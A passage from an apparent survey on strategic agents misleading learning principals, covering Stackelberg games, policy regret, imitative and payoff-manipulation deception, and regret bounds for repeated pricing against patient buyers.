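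- At p = 0.4, playing R for ever is worth 6. Playing L is worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 9.2 = 8.68.

The agent therefore plays L twice, even though R would give it a higher payoff in both rounds, and then plays R forever. The principal ends up with 2 per round. An agent with γ between 0.5 and 0.75 plays L once and settles at p = 0.2, and the principal ends up with 2.2. If γ is below 0.5, the agent plays R from the start and the principal gets 2.4.

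The same method works for any rule with a small memory. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, applies it to tit-for-tat, which remembers only the opponent's last move and copies it. The game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.6, the best response is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which is worth 7.81, compared with 7.50 for always cooperating. With γ = 0.8, always cooperating is worth 15.0 and alternating only 13.9.

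Larger memories make the problem much harder. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) points out that a mean-based learner's state consists of the running total for each of its actions. The free-fall contract worked by steering a learning agent's totals, and an agent can also steer the totals of a learning principal. Deng and colleagues left open how to solve this problem efficiently. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) shows that computing the best strategy against a standard learning algorithm can be intractable, so an agent can know the rule completely and still be unable to find the best way to exploit it.

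### A patient agent and a careful search

Suppose the principal searches over many values of p, and the agent plays R only when p is at most 0.01. The principal concludes that p = 0.01 is its best choice. It earns 2.01 a round and the agent earns 0.99, compared with 2.5 and 0.5 in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. If the agent plays R only when p is exactly 0, the principal gets 2 and the agent gets 1.

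The agent responds just as a rational agent would if its payoff at (D, R) were 1/99 instead of 1, so a principal who doesn't know the payoffs can't recognise the responses as false. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) works out which outcomes an agent can bring about if it can respond however it likes. The principal must get at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee whatever the agent does. In this game that is 1, which the principal can guarantee by always playing U.

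This condition also allows the agent to play L against every p, so that the principal learns to play U and both get 1. The agent does equally well either way, but the principal gets 1 instead of 2.

The agent is best-responding to the principal's search, but the search is not part of an equilibrium in policies, because a principal who knew the agent's payoffs would instead commit to p = 0.49 in every round, whatever the agent did. The agent would have no reason to play L, since it could not change p, and the principal would earn 2.49. A principal who doesn't know the payoffs has to let the agent's responses affect p, which gives the agent a reason to mislead the principal.

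### Stackelberg regret and policy regret

Stackelberg regret measures the principal's loss against an agent who best-responds. If the principal plays x_t and the agent responds with y_t in round t, it is

max over x of Σ_t [ u(x, br(x)) − u(x_t, y_t) ],

where br(x) is the agent's best response to x, with ties in the principal's favour. A principal who has settled on p = 0.01 has Stackelberg regret of 2.5 − 2.01 = 0.49 a round.

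Ordinary regret replaces br(x) with y_t, the action the agent actually took. The agent played R every time, so U would have earned 3 a round, and ordinary regret is 0.99 a round. But the principal could not have earned 3, because the agent would have noticed the switch to U and played L. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) explains that ordinary regret describes a peculiar situation in which the opponent reacts to the player's original actions while the player secretly takes others.

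Policy regret allows for the reaction. It is

max over x of Σ_t [ u(x, r(x)) − u(x_t, y_t) ],

where r(x) is what the agent would have done if the principal had played x throughout. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines this for an opponent who responds in a fixed way to the last m policies. After m rounds of the same policy, the response settles down to r(x). If playing R only when p is at most 0.01 is a fixed habit of the agent's, then p = 0.01 really is the principal's best choice.

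| Measure | What the agent does if the principal changes its action | Principal's best alternative | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regret | Keeps playing R | 3 | 0.99 |
| Stackelberg regret | Best-responds in every round | 2.5 | 0.49 |
| Policy regret | Keeps its habit | 2.01 | 0 |

The policy regret of zero is misleading if the agent adopted its habit because of the principal's rule. If the principal had announced a single p for the whole game, a forward-looking agent would have gained nothing by playing L and would have best-responded. If r(x) describes this agent, policy regret equals Stackelberg regret, 0.49. So to use policy regret, we need to decide whether the agent's reactions are fixed or would change with the rule.

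Low ordinary regret does not guarantee low policy regret. If the principal always plays U against the agent with the fixed habit, the agent always plays L and the principal gets 1. Its ordinary regret is zero, because U is the better row against L, but its policy regret is 1.01 a round. When the opponent's memory is limited, *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* proposes that the player hold each action for a batch of rounds longer than that memory, so that the player sees the opponent's settled response. An algorithm whose ordinary regret grows as √T then has policy regret of order T^(2/3). Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) note in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that against some opponents with unlimited memory, every algorithm's policy regret grows in proportion to T.

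### When the principal is free to change its mind

A principal who hasn't committed will act on whatever it has learned, and the agent will expect this. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium consists of a strategy for each player and a belief for every point at which a player may have to act. From each of these points on, a player's strategy must be its best choice given its beliefs. The beliefs must also follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. After seeing a response y, the principal's belief that the agent has type θ is

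P(θ | y) = P(θ) P(y | θ) / P(y),

where P(θ) is its belief beforehand, P(y | θ) is the probability that type θ responds with y under its equilibrium strategy, and P(y) is the total probability of y over all types.

*Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (2014) uses this concept for a seller who offers the same buyer a fish every day and can't credibly promise tomorrow's price. Suppose there are only two days, and the buyer values a fish at 0.80 or 0.50 with equal probability. The seller asks 0.75 on the first day. If γ is above 1/6, the game that follows has an equilibrium in which both types refuse. The seller learns nothing from the refusal and asks 0.50 on the second day, which either type will pay, because asking 0.80 would earn only 0.40 on average.

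Whether this is an equilibrium depends on what the seller would believe if the buyer accepted today's offer. Neither type ever does, so acceptance has probability zero and Bayes' rule does not determine that belief. If the seller would infer a high value from acceptance, it would ask 0.80 tomorrow. The high-value buyer would then gain 0.05 today but lose the chance to gain 0.30 tomorrow, so it refuses. If the seller would infer nothing from acceptance, it would still ask 0.50 tomorrow. The high-value buyer would then accept both offers, so this would not be an equilibrium.

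Authors restrict beliefs after such surprises in different ways. *Sequential Bayesian Learning with A Self-Interested Coordinator* (2023) requires only that beliefs be reasonable, and notes that the literature interprets this in several ways. *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types* (2020) allows any belief right after a zero-probability event but applies Bayes' rule again wherever possible. The weakest versions of the concept have no such restrictions and, according to *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021), may rest on "irrational" beliefs. They may also fail to be subgame perfect, so a player may rely on a threat it would not want to carry out. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) rules out such threats by requiring beliefs to fit a single ranking of histories from more to less plausible.

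Even without private information, repeated play can have very many equilibria. According to the folk theorem, which Garrido-Merchán discusses, players who are patient enough can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than the other could hold them to. They do so by threatening to punish anyone who deviates. In the two-by-two game, the agent can hold the principal to 1 by always playing L, and the principal can hold the agent to 0.5 by playing U half the time. The principal's equilibrium payoff can therefore be anything between 1 and 2.5, so we learn very little from knowing that the two sides have reached an equilibrium.

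### When both sides minimise regret

Sometimes neither side plans ahead, and both run algorithms that keep their own regret low. Suppose a mediator draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and tells each side its part. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither side would do better on average by ignoring the mediator and always taking one fixed action. Hartline (2026) shows in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that two players have no regret exactly when the distribution of action pairs they have played is a coarse correlated equilibrium. No swap regret corresponds to a correlated equilibrium, in which neither side wants to depart from its recommended action even after hearing it. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated one.

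A game often has many coarse correlated equilibria, and the concept describes only average play. Hartline gives a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which two players who keep best-responding to each other cycle through the same six pairs of moves forever. Their average play is a correlated equilibrium, but their moves never converge.

The definition also assumes that if one side switched to a fixed action, the other would carry on as before. Arora and colleagues drop this assumption. Their policy equilibrium describes the long-run play of two sides with no policy regret. Every coarse correlated equilibrium is a policy equilibrium, but some policy equilibria are not coarse correlated equilibria.

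The two-by-two game has only one coarse correlated equilibrium. A no-regret principal almost never plays D, because U always earns 1 more, and a no-regret agent then plays L. Both get 1 per round, which is 1.5 less than the principal could earn by committing. The principal might therefore prefer a different algorithm if the agent could see which one it had chosen. Choosing the algorithms then becomes a game itself, and its solution is a meta-game equilibrium.

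## How can an agent mislead a principal that learns from its behaviour?

An agent can mislead a learning principal in four main ways, each of which gives up something now for better terms later.

| Response | Cost now | Gain later |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a good offer | The surplus from the deal | A better offer |
| Imitating another type | The loss from acting on that type's preferences where they differ from the agent's own | The terms the principal offers that type |
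| Answering as if its payoffs were different | The loss from each false answer while the principal searches | The best terms that any invented payoffs can bring about |
| Behaving like everyone else | The loss to any type that would prefer another action | Terms that reflect only what the principal believed at the start |

These methods overlap, since a buyer who refuses a good price, or a worker who holds back effort to keep targets low, is also acting like a different type. But they require different amounts of knowledge. A buyer who refuses a price only needs to expect that refusals lower it, while an agent that wants to invent the best false payoffs has to work out how the principal would respond to each set it might invent.

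### Imitating another type

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent who behaves throughout as another type would. In the main example, a defender can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher attacks one. Black-market prices determine whether the poacher is type A or type B, and the two types are equally likely.

| Area patrolled | Area attacked | Defender | Type A | Type B |
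|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against type A, the defender should patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time. Type A then expects 0 from attacking either area and breaks the tie in the defender's favour by attacking area 1, which gives the defender 1/2. Against type B, the defender should patrol each area half the time, and both sides get 0.

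If type A imitates type B, the defender patrols each area half the time, and type A attacks area 1 for an expected payoff of 1 instead of 0. Both types now behave identically, so the defender can't tell them apart and gets 0 from each.

The defender can prevent this by committing in advance to a menu, which lists a patrol for every type the poacher may appear to be. The best menu here keeps both patrols almost unchanged, but against an apparent type B the defender patrols area 1 just over half the time. A real type B then attacks area 2, which lowers the defender's payoff by 0.005. A type A imitating type B must also attack area 2, for an expected payoff of −1/3, so it does better to behave as itself and get 0.

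The menu earns the defender 0.2475 on average, compared with 0.25 if poachers were always honest and 0 if the defender ignored the deception. Using one patrol against both types would also earn at most 0. The defender accepts a slightly lower payoff against type B to make imitating type B less attractive.

Finding the best menu is much harder with many types. With n types, a principal can quickly find a menu worth at least 1/n of the best one by concentrating on a single type. Gan and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a noticeably better fraction unless P = NP, which would make a huge class of apparently hard problems easy. The problem becomes easy again if the menu can include lotteries and must make honesty the best choice for every type. Lotteries can also raise the principal's payoff. In an example with three equally likely poachers, the defender gets at most 1/3 from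 the best menu without lotteries, but 2/3 from a menu with one. The lottery randomises which area one apparent type is to attack, so an imitator who wants only one of the areas can't count on getting it.

### When every type looks the same

Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) found in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that imitation can leave the principal with no useful information. They study security games, in which a defender divides limited protection among several targets. In their example, the defender has one guard for two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack succeeds on either target, while the attacker gains 3 on A and 1 on B. If an attack fails, both get 0.

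If the attacker is honest, the defender learns to guard A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter. The attacker expects 3/4 from either target and attacks A, and the defender loses 1/4 on average. If the attacker instead behaves as though A were worth only 1, the defender learns to guard each target half the time. The attacker then expects 3/2 from attacking A, and the defender loses 1/2 on average.

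The attacker has made the game look zero-sum, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The defender responds with its maximin strategy, which gives it the highest payoff it can guarantee whatever the attacker does. In these security games, the attacker can always do as well by leading the defender to this strategy as by telling any other lie. But the defender could have worked out the strategy from its own payoffs, without observing any attacks. If the defender considers a zero-sum attacker possible, every type of attacker normally has a reason to imitate one.

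The defender can discourage the lie in this example by guarding B only 49% of the time when it thinks 50% would be best. An attacker who keeps up the pretence must then attack B, and gets 0.51 instead of the 0.75 it would get by being honest.

In both studies, simulations with randomly generated payoffs suggest that deception often reduces the principal's payoff only slightly on average, though this depends heavily on which types are possible. In the security games, the loss from ignoring deception was marginal until the set of types included a zero-sum attacker, and then it became large. A small average loss is therefore little reassurance to a principal if there is one type that every agent would like to imitate.

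### Inventing payoffs

An agent that isn't limited to a list of types can pretend to have whatever payoffs benefit it most. Birmpas and colleagues use the following game to show how much the agent can gain by doing this. The principal picks a row, the agent picks a column, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The principal's payoff is listed first.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, α |
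| Row 2 | 0, 1 | 0, α |

If the principal commits to playing row 1 with probability x, the agent expects 1 − x from column 1 and α from column 2. The principal gets x if the agent plays column 1 and nothing otherwise, so it wants the highest x at which the agent still plays column 1. That x is 1 − α, which leaves the agent with α. If α is 0.2, the principal gets 0.8 and the agent gets 0.2.

Now suppose the agent answers as if column 2 were worth 1 to it. It then plays column 1 only when x is 0, where the principal gets 0 and the agent gets 1. The lie multiplies the agent's payoff by 1/α, which grows without limit as α approaches 0.

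The principal now gets 0 whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer x = 0. With any other x, the agent would have to play column 2 and would get only α. The agent can avoid this by claiming that column 2 is worth 0.99. The principal's best commitment is then x = 0.01, which gives the principal 0.01 instead of 0 and the agent 0.99.

Lying reduces the agent's earnings during the search. If α is 0.2 and the principal looks for the highest acceptable x by halving, it tries 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The agent earns 0.2 for each of six false answers, a total of 1.2, whereas honest answers would have earned it about 1.57 over the same six rounds. Once the principal settles at x = 0.01, the agent gains 0.79 in every round, so the first of these rounds more than makes up for the loss.

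### Which outcomes the agent can bring about

An outcome consists of a commitment by the principal and a response by the agent. An agent who can respond however it likes can bring about any outcome that gives the principal at least its maximin payoff. To do so, it gives the desired response to the desired commitment, and responds to every other commitment in whatever way is worst for the principal. No other commitment then earns the principal more than its maximin payoff. The agent can't force the principal's payoff below that level, because the principal could switch to its maximin strategy and do better however the agent responds.

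In the α game, the principal's maximin payoff is 0 because the agent can always play column 2. The agent can therefore take everything.

But such blunt threats can reveal that the agent is misleading the principal. Suppose the agent wanted the principal to settle at x = 0.3, and so played column 1 there and column 2 everywhere else. This would be optimal only for an agent that was indifferent between the columns at every x. Expected payoffs are linear in x, so if column 2 is at least as good as column 1 at both 0.2 and 0.4, it is also at least as good at 0.3.

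The same reasoning applies with more rows. The commitments to which a given response is best form a convex region, meaning that any mixture of two commitments in the region is also in it. The agent's answers are therefore believable only if they divide the principal's commitments into convex regions with flat boundaries, with one region for each response the agent uses.

In the example, the agent can fix the problem by playing column 1 for every x up to 0.3 and column 2 above it. The principal earns less at a lower x, so it still chooses 0.3. In general, the agent gives the desired response wherever that response would earn the principal no more than the desired outcome does, and gives the worst response for the principal elsewhere. Birmpas and colleagues prove that the agent can still bring about every outcome with these more believable answers that it could with arbitrary ones.

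Convex regions don't guarantee that any payoffs fit the answers. With three rows, an agent might play column 1 whenever the first row has a probability of at least 1/2, and otherwise play column 2 or column 3, depending on whether the second or third row is more likely. Consider three commitments that all give the first row a probability of 1/2:

- If the other half goes to the third row, columns 1 and 3 tie and both beat column 2.
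- If the other half is split equally between the second and third rows, all three columns tie.
- If the other half goes to the second row, columns 1 and 2 tie.

The advantage of column 1 over column 2 would have to be positive, then zero, then zero again at equal steps along a straight line, which is impossible because it changes at a constant rate along that line.

This matters if the principal can ask about the agent's payoffs directly, or checks whether the answers fit some set of payoffs. Even then, the agent can bring about every outcome that meets the maximin condition, though it may need a different pattern of answers. Birmpas and colleagues show how to find the best false payoffs in polynomial time, so that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game:

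1. For each of its own actions j, the agent finds the commitment x that maximises its true payoff u_A(x, j), subject to u_P(x, j) ≥ M. Here u_P is the principal's payoff and M is its maximin payoff. This is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.
2. It picks the action with the highest result. In the α game, column 1 allows up to 1 and column 2 allows α, so it picks column 1 with x = 0.
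3. It selects some of its other actions and claims that their payoffs are the exact opposite of the principal's. Whenever it uses one of these, it then uses the one that is worst for the principal.
4. It sets the false payoff from the desired action so that this action is best at x, but never at a commitment where the principal would earn more from it than at x.

The hard part of the proof is showing that a suitable selection and scaling always exist.

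The false payoffs may leave the principal with several equally good commitments, as in the α game. If the principal has only one best action against each of the agent's actions, the agent can make the desired commitment the only best one by sacrificing an arbitrarily small amount of payoff. Without this condition, the agent may lose everything, as in a game from Birmpas and colleagues where it could get 1 if the principal happened to choose the right commitment, but can't guarantee itself more than 0. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (Chen, Deng and Li, 2022) shows that an agent can also compute its best lie in polynomial time when the players take several turns, whether it assumes the principal will break ties in its favour or relies only on lies that leave the principal a single best commitment.

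### What the agent has to know

The agent needs to know the principal's payoffs for this calculation, and often it doesn't. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows that the agent can learn what it needs by experimenting. It approaches the principal under many false identities, for example by opening several accounts on an online platform, and under each identity it acts as if it had different payoffs. The principal takes the identities for different customers and commits to the strategy that is best against each one.

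The agent can find out which row the principal prefers against column 1 by creating an identity that always plays column 1 and seeing what the principal commits to. It can combine more elaborate identities to find its best false payoffs, and the number of experiments this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the game. A principal trying to learn an agent's responses may need exponentially many queries in the worst case, so ignorance can hurt the principal much more than the agent.

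This result assumes that the agent can ask whether a particular outcome is one of the principal's best under the claimed payoffs. In practice, the agent might see only the one commitment that the principal happens to choose, and Chen and colleagues leave that case open.

In *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Yu and Chen, 2024), the principal and the agent both learn while they play. In the paper's example, the principal chooses a single action each round, and the agent sees it before responding.

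| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| a₂ | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

An honest agent always plays b₁, so the principal learns to play a₁ and the agent gets 0.1. If the agent instead answers a₁ with b₂, it loses 0.05 each time, but a₁ appears to be worth only 0.1 to the principal. The principal then switches to a₂, where it gets 0.2 and the agent gets 1. The agent only has to misrepresent its response to a₁, since b₁ is its true best response to a₂.

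Yu and Chen show that an agent can learn how to mislead the principal from noisy observations of both sides' rewards. They also argue that an agent who sees only its own rewards can't manipulate the principal and should best-respond. This seems too strong, because such an agent still sees the principal's actions and could answer a₁ with b₂ for a while to check whether the principal moves to a₂. Chen, Deng and colleagues study an agent that learns from the principal's choices in much the same way, though with the help of false identities.

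### Keeping up the pretence

Most of these results assume that the agent keeps acting as its false type after the principal has finished learning. Often the agent loses nothing by doing so, because the action that fits its false type is also its true best response. In the α game at x = 0.01, column 1 is the best response for both the true and the false type. Similarly, a type A poacher facing equal patrols attacks the area it really prefers.

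In other games, the agent has to keep giving up a higher payoff to maintain the deception. Gan and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. The principal moves first and would normally defect, because it expects the agent to defect either way. If the agent pretends to value mutual cooperation at 1, the principal commits to cooperating. Both then get −1 instead of −2, so the deception helps the principal too. But the agent could get 0 in any round by defecting, and a principal who noticed would go back to defecting.

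If the principal stopped learning after a trial period, the agent could then drop the pretence without the principal reacting. The menu that protected the defender from poachers would no longer work. Type A could imitate type B until the defender fixed its patrol and then attack area 1 for a payoff of about 1. The defender would average about −0.0025, slightly worse than if it had ignored the deception from the start. Gan and colleagues leave this case to future work, but expect that a suitable menu could still guarantee the defender the payoff from the best single patrol, which is 0 here.

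### A principal who expects manipulation

*Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies how well a principal can learn if it knows the agent may be manipulating it. The principal announces how it will estimate the agent's type from noisy observations of the agent's actions, and the agent then decides how far to depart from its best response.

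With one choice of parameters, the model describes two parties sharing a job whose size only the agent knows. The principal contributes a fifth of its estimate of the size. The agent's cost in each round is the square of its own contribution plus the square of the amount left undone. If the job has size 1 and the principal knows this, the principal contributes 0.2 and the agent contributes 0.4, so the agent's cost is 0.32. The agent would like the principal to believe that the size is 5, because the principal would then do the whole job.

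To look like an agent with a job of size 1.1, the agent must contribute 0.05 more than its best response in every round. This raises its cost by 0.005, but once the principal is convinced, the principal's larger contribution lowers the agent's cost by about 0.016. Pretending that the size is 1.5 would raise the agent's cost by 0.125 and lower it by only 0.075. The agent benefits only from small exaggerations, because the added cost grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the reduction at first grows in proportion to it.

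Better statistics can't solve this problem. If the principal's rule accurately distinguishes size 1 from size 1.1, an agent with a job of size 1 has a reason to imitate the larger size. Güçlü and colleagues use this argument to find the lowest regret that any learning rule can guarantee. Let C be the agent's manipulation budget, a limit on the expected sum of its squared departures from its best response, multiplied by a constant. Over T rounds, the principal's regret is then of order

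max{log T, min{C, T}}.

Ignoring constants, this total loss over 10,000 rounds is about 9 with no manipulation, 100 with a manipulation budget of 100, and 10,000 with a budget of 10,000. When the budget equals the number of rounds, as in the last case, the principal's average loss per round doesn't shrink however long it learns. A simple learning rule achieves this rate, so the principal can't improve on it by estimating the type more cleverly. The model holds fixed how the principal's contribution depends on the estimate, and the principal might do better by changing that.

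More manipulation doesn't always increase the principal's regret under a given rule. Güçlü and colleagues give an example in which the principal's rule is biased and the agent's manipulation happens to push the estimate back towards the truth. A small manipulation budget therefore lowers the principal's regret, but a larger one lets the agent push the estimate too far, and the regret rises again.

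## How much can a seller learn from a patient buyer?

Güçlü and colleagues take the agent's manipulation budget as given. In repeated pricing, the buyer's patience determines how much manipulation it is willing to do, and the seller's resulting loss is known almost exactly.

In the model of Amin and colleagues, the seller posts a price between 0 and 1 to the same buyer in each of T rounds. The seller values revenue equally in every round, while the buyer discounts by γ. Many auctions on online advertising exchanges resemble this model because they attract a single bidder, so the reserve price, the lowest bid the seller will accept, acts as a posted price.

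Over T rounds, the buyer's effective horizon is T_γ = 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1), which is close to 1/(1 − γ) in a long game and equals T without discounting.

### A loss that no seller can avoid

Amin and colleagues prove that for every pricing algorithm there is some buyer against whom the seller's strategic regret is at least T_γ/12. Their proof reduces the repeated game to a single sale. In that sale, the seller asks the buyer for its value and works out how a buyer with that value would play the whole repeated game. The seller then picks one round at random, choosing round t with probability γ^(t−1)/T_γ, and carries out that round's outcome.

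The buyer's expected gain from a report is therefore the discounted total it would get by playing as that type, divided by T_γ. No other type's plan can be better for the buyer than its own best plan, so it reports truthfully. Every learning algorithm thus corresponds to a truthful single sale, and the algorithm's regret is at least T_γ times the seller's shortfall in that sale. (The seller counts later rounds in full, but this can't reduce its loss. The buyer is free to stop buying at any point, so it never plans to lose money from then on.)

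However the seller runs a single sale, there is some possible buyer from whom it earns less than the buyer's value for the good. Zuo shows this with only two possible values, say 1/2 and 1. Let q be the probability that a buyer with the low value gets the good.

- The low-value buyer will pay at most q/2 on average, so the seller falls short of 1/2 by at least (1 − q)/2.
- The high-value buyer could imitate the low-value one and keep at least q/2. The seller must leave it that much to make it report truthfully.

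The amount left to the high-value buyer is an information rent, a payoff that an agent keeps because the principal doesn't know its type. The seller can reduce the rent by selling less often to the low-value buyer, but then it loses revenue from that buyer. Whatever q is, one of the two losses is at least 1/4, so regret in the repeated game is at least T_γ/4.

With γ = 0.9, the seller may lose only 2.5 in total, even over a million rounds. With γ = 1, it loses at least 1/4 per round on average against one of the two buyers, however long the game lasts. So no algorithm can have vanishing regret (an average loss per round that shrinks to zero) against every buyer who doesn't discount.

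This limits how a seller can use information, not whether it can get it. Amin and colleagues point out that a seller that sets prices at random, ignoring all earlier answers, gives the buyer no reason to lie and so soon learns what the buyer will pay. But if the seller had planned to act on this knowledge, the buyer would have answered differently.

The limit is similar for a seller who already knows how likely each value is. If a patient buyer's value is equally likely to be 0.80 or 0.50, the seller can do no better than charge 0.50 every time. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this the No Learning Theorem and shows that pricing is unusual. In other leader–follower games with randomly drawn payoffs, as the number of follower types grows, the leader can almost always beat the best unchanging policy by learning, even if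 the follower is just as patient. One likely reason is that every buyer wants a lower price, whereas the types in other games may want different things.

### Why cutting the price slowly is not enough

Amin and colleagues' price-cutting algorithm learns from a buyer who discounts the future. If each cut is small, the buyer has to refuse many trades to lower the price much. The seller's regret is then at most of order T_γ√T.

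Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, show that much of this loss occurs even when the buyer answers truthfully. If the seller only lowers its price and stops lowering it at the first acceptance, its regret is at least √(T − √T)/4 against some truthful buyer. With small cuts, the seller faces many refusals before the first sale, while large cuts can leave the final price well below the buyer's value.

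Suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/2 and 1. With price cuts of 0.01, a truthful buyer costs the seller an average of about 17 in refused sales and another 50 because the price settles below the buyer's value. Cuts of 0.001 raise the total from 67 to about 170, and cuts of 0.05 raise it to about 250.

A search by halving would need only about 14 offers, but a single false refusal at the start would throw it off for good.

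### Making a refusal expensive

Mohri and Muñoz Medina keep the fast search but make the seller repeat a refused price for several rounds before lowering it. A buyer who wants a lower price must go without the good for all of those rounds.

To see when a buyer no longer gains from a false refusal, suppose the game has no fixed end, the price p is below the buyer's value v, and the seller offers a refused price r times in total before moving on. Let d be the largest amount by which later prices can fall below p after a refusal, and let u be the next price increase after an acceptance.

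- If the buyer refuses, it gets nothing for r rounds and at most v − p + d in each round after that. This is worth at most γ^r (v − p + d)/(1 − γ).
- If the buyer accepts, it gets v − p now. It can then refuse the next price, p + u, until the seller gives up, and no later price will be higher than that. This is worth at least v − p + γ^(r+1) (v − p − u)/(1 − γ).

Refusing can pay only if the first amount is larger than the second. Collecting the terms in v − p gives

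v − p < γ^r (d + γu) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ^r)].

The right-hand side shrinks quickly as r grows. With γ = 0.9, r = 100 and price changes of at most 1/2, it is about 0.00025. A buyer might still refuse a price below its value, but only if the two are within 0.00025 of each other, so the seller loses little by believing the refusal.

In the earlier example, the price fell from 0.75 to 0.50 after one refusal. If the price fell only after repeated refusals, a buyer with a value of 0.80 and γ = 0.9 would still gain slightly from refusing 0.75 seventeen times, but not eighteen. The inequality rules out the lie only from 38 repeats, because it is based on worst-case assumptions about later prices.

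Repeating a price is expensive for the seller too, since it now loses r sales with every honest refusal. It loses very little when an accepted price is slightly too low, so it needs a search with few refusals. Mohri and Muñoz Medina use one by Kleinberg and Leighton that raises the price in equal steps until the buyer refuses, then returns to the last accepted price and continues with much smaller steps. The steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, each the square of the one before. Leaving out offers of 1, a buyer with a value of 0.80 accepts 0.50 and 0.75, refuses 0.8125, then accepts twelve small increases, up to 0.797, and refuses 0.801.

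The buyer refuses at most one price in each phase of the search, and a billion rounds require at most six phases. With γ = 0.9 and about 200 repeats, regret is at most about 1,200. An algorithm that only cuts prices would have regret of at least 7,900 against some buyer over the same billion rounds, even if buyers are truthful. In general, the new algorithm's regret is of order T_γ log T log log T. But to choose the number of repeats well, the seller must know roughly how patient the buyer can be.

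### When the seller does not know how long the game will last

The number of repeats also depends on T. Drutsa (2017), in *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions*, notes that an advertising exchange usually doesn't know how long a buyer will stay, so the seller has to fix the number of repeats for its early prices in advance. A buyer whose value is only just above such a price will still refuse it. If the seller treats the refusal as final and never again asks for more than that price, it loses money in every later round.

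Perhaps few buyers are in this position. If the seller holds the price at 0.75 for 100 rounds before cutting it permanently to 0.50, a buyer with γ = 0.9 gains by refusing only if its value exceeds 0.75 by less than about 0.000007. But regret measures the worst case, and against such a buyer it grows in proportion to T. Drutsa's earlier work had shown that repeating prices cannot prevent this growth as long as refusals are final.

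The remedy in that work is to offer refused prices again later, and sometimes higher ones, but never a price below one the buyer has accepted. Drutsa's 2017 paper adds an algorithm that never lowers its price. For a fixed γ, both have regret of order log log T without knowing T in advance. In base 2, log log T is about 5 for a billion rounds and 6 for a billion billion. No algorithm that posts a single price each round can achieve a lower order of regret, because Kleinberg and Leighton proved the same lower bound for myopic buyers.

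### The best bounds for a fixed value

The log log T bound treats γ as fixed, so it doesn't show how the bound grows as the buyer becomes more patient. According to Haghtalab and colleagues, the bound for Drutsa's earlier algorithm is of order T_γ log T_γ log log T when γ is included. They delay the use of each answer, which reduces the bound to order log T + T_γ log T_γ. This is better once T_γ exceeds roughly log T. If the seller doesn't know γ, their bound becomes about log T × (T_γ + log T).

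Zuo removes the remaining gap by giving the buyer a choice of two options each round. Suppose the seller knows the value lies between 0.60 and 0.80. It offers the whole good for 0.62, or 80% of it for 0.48, where 80% can mean a lower tier of service or an 80% chance of getting the good. A buyer with a value of 0.75 gets 0.13 from the first option and 0.12 from the second, while a buyer with a value of 0.65 gets 0.03 and 0.04. The seller therefore learns from the choice which half of the range the value is in. If the seller had posted a price of 0.70 instead, the buyer with the value of 0.65 would have refused and the seller would have earned nothing.

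The seller repeats the same menu for a whole phase and stops trading for good if the buyer switches options partway through. A buyer who wants to mislead the seller must therefore choose the worse option in every round of the phase. Zuo sets the length of each phase so that misleading the seller isn't worthwhile, except for buyers near the middle of the range, for whom either answer is accurate enough. The phases get longer as the range narrows, but the loss per round falls faster, and total regret is of order T_γ.

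| Buyer's value | What the seller does | Regret at most of order | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Cuts the price after each refusal | T_γ√T | Amin and colleagues |
| Fixed | Repeats refused prices | T_γ log T log log T | Mohri and Muñoz Medina |
| Fixed | Repeats refused prices and later goes above them | log log T, for a fixed γ | Drutsa |
| Fixed | Delays its use of each answer | log T + T_γ log T_γ | Haghtalab and colleagues |
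| Fixed | Offers two options | T_γ | Zuo |
| Random | Delays its use of each answer | √T + T_γ, ignoring logarithms | Haghtalab and colleagues |

So for a fixed value, only the loss of order T_γ is unavoidable. Whether it matters depends on how T_γ compares with T. If γ = 0.999 and the game lasts 100,000 rounds, the two-value argument gives an unavoidable loss of 0.0025 per round. If the game lasts 2,000 rounds, the loss is at least 0.11 per round.

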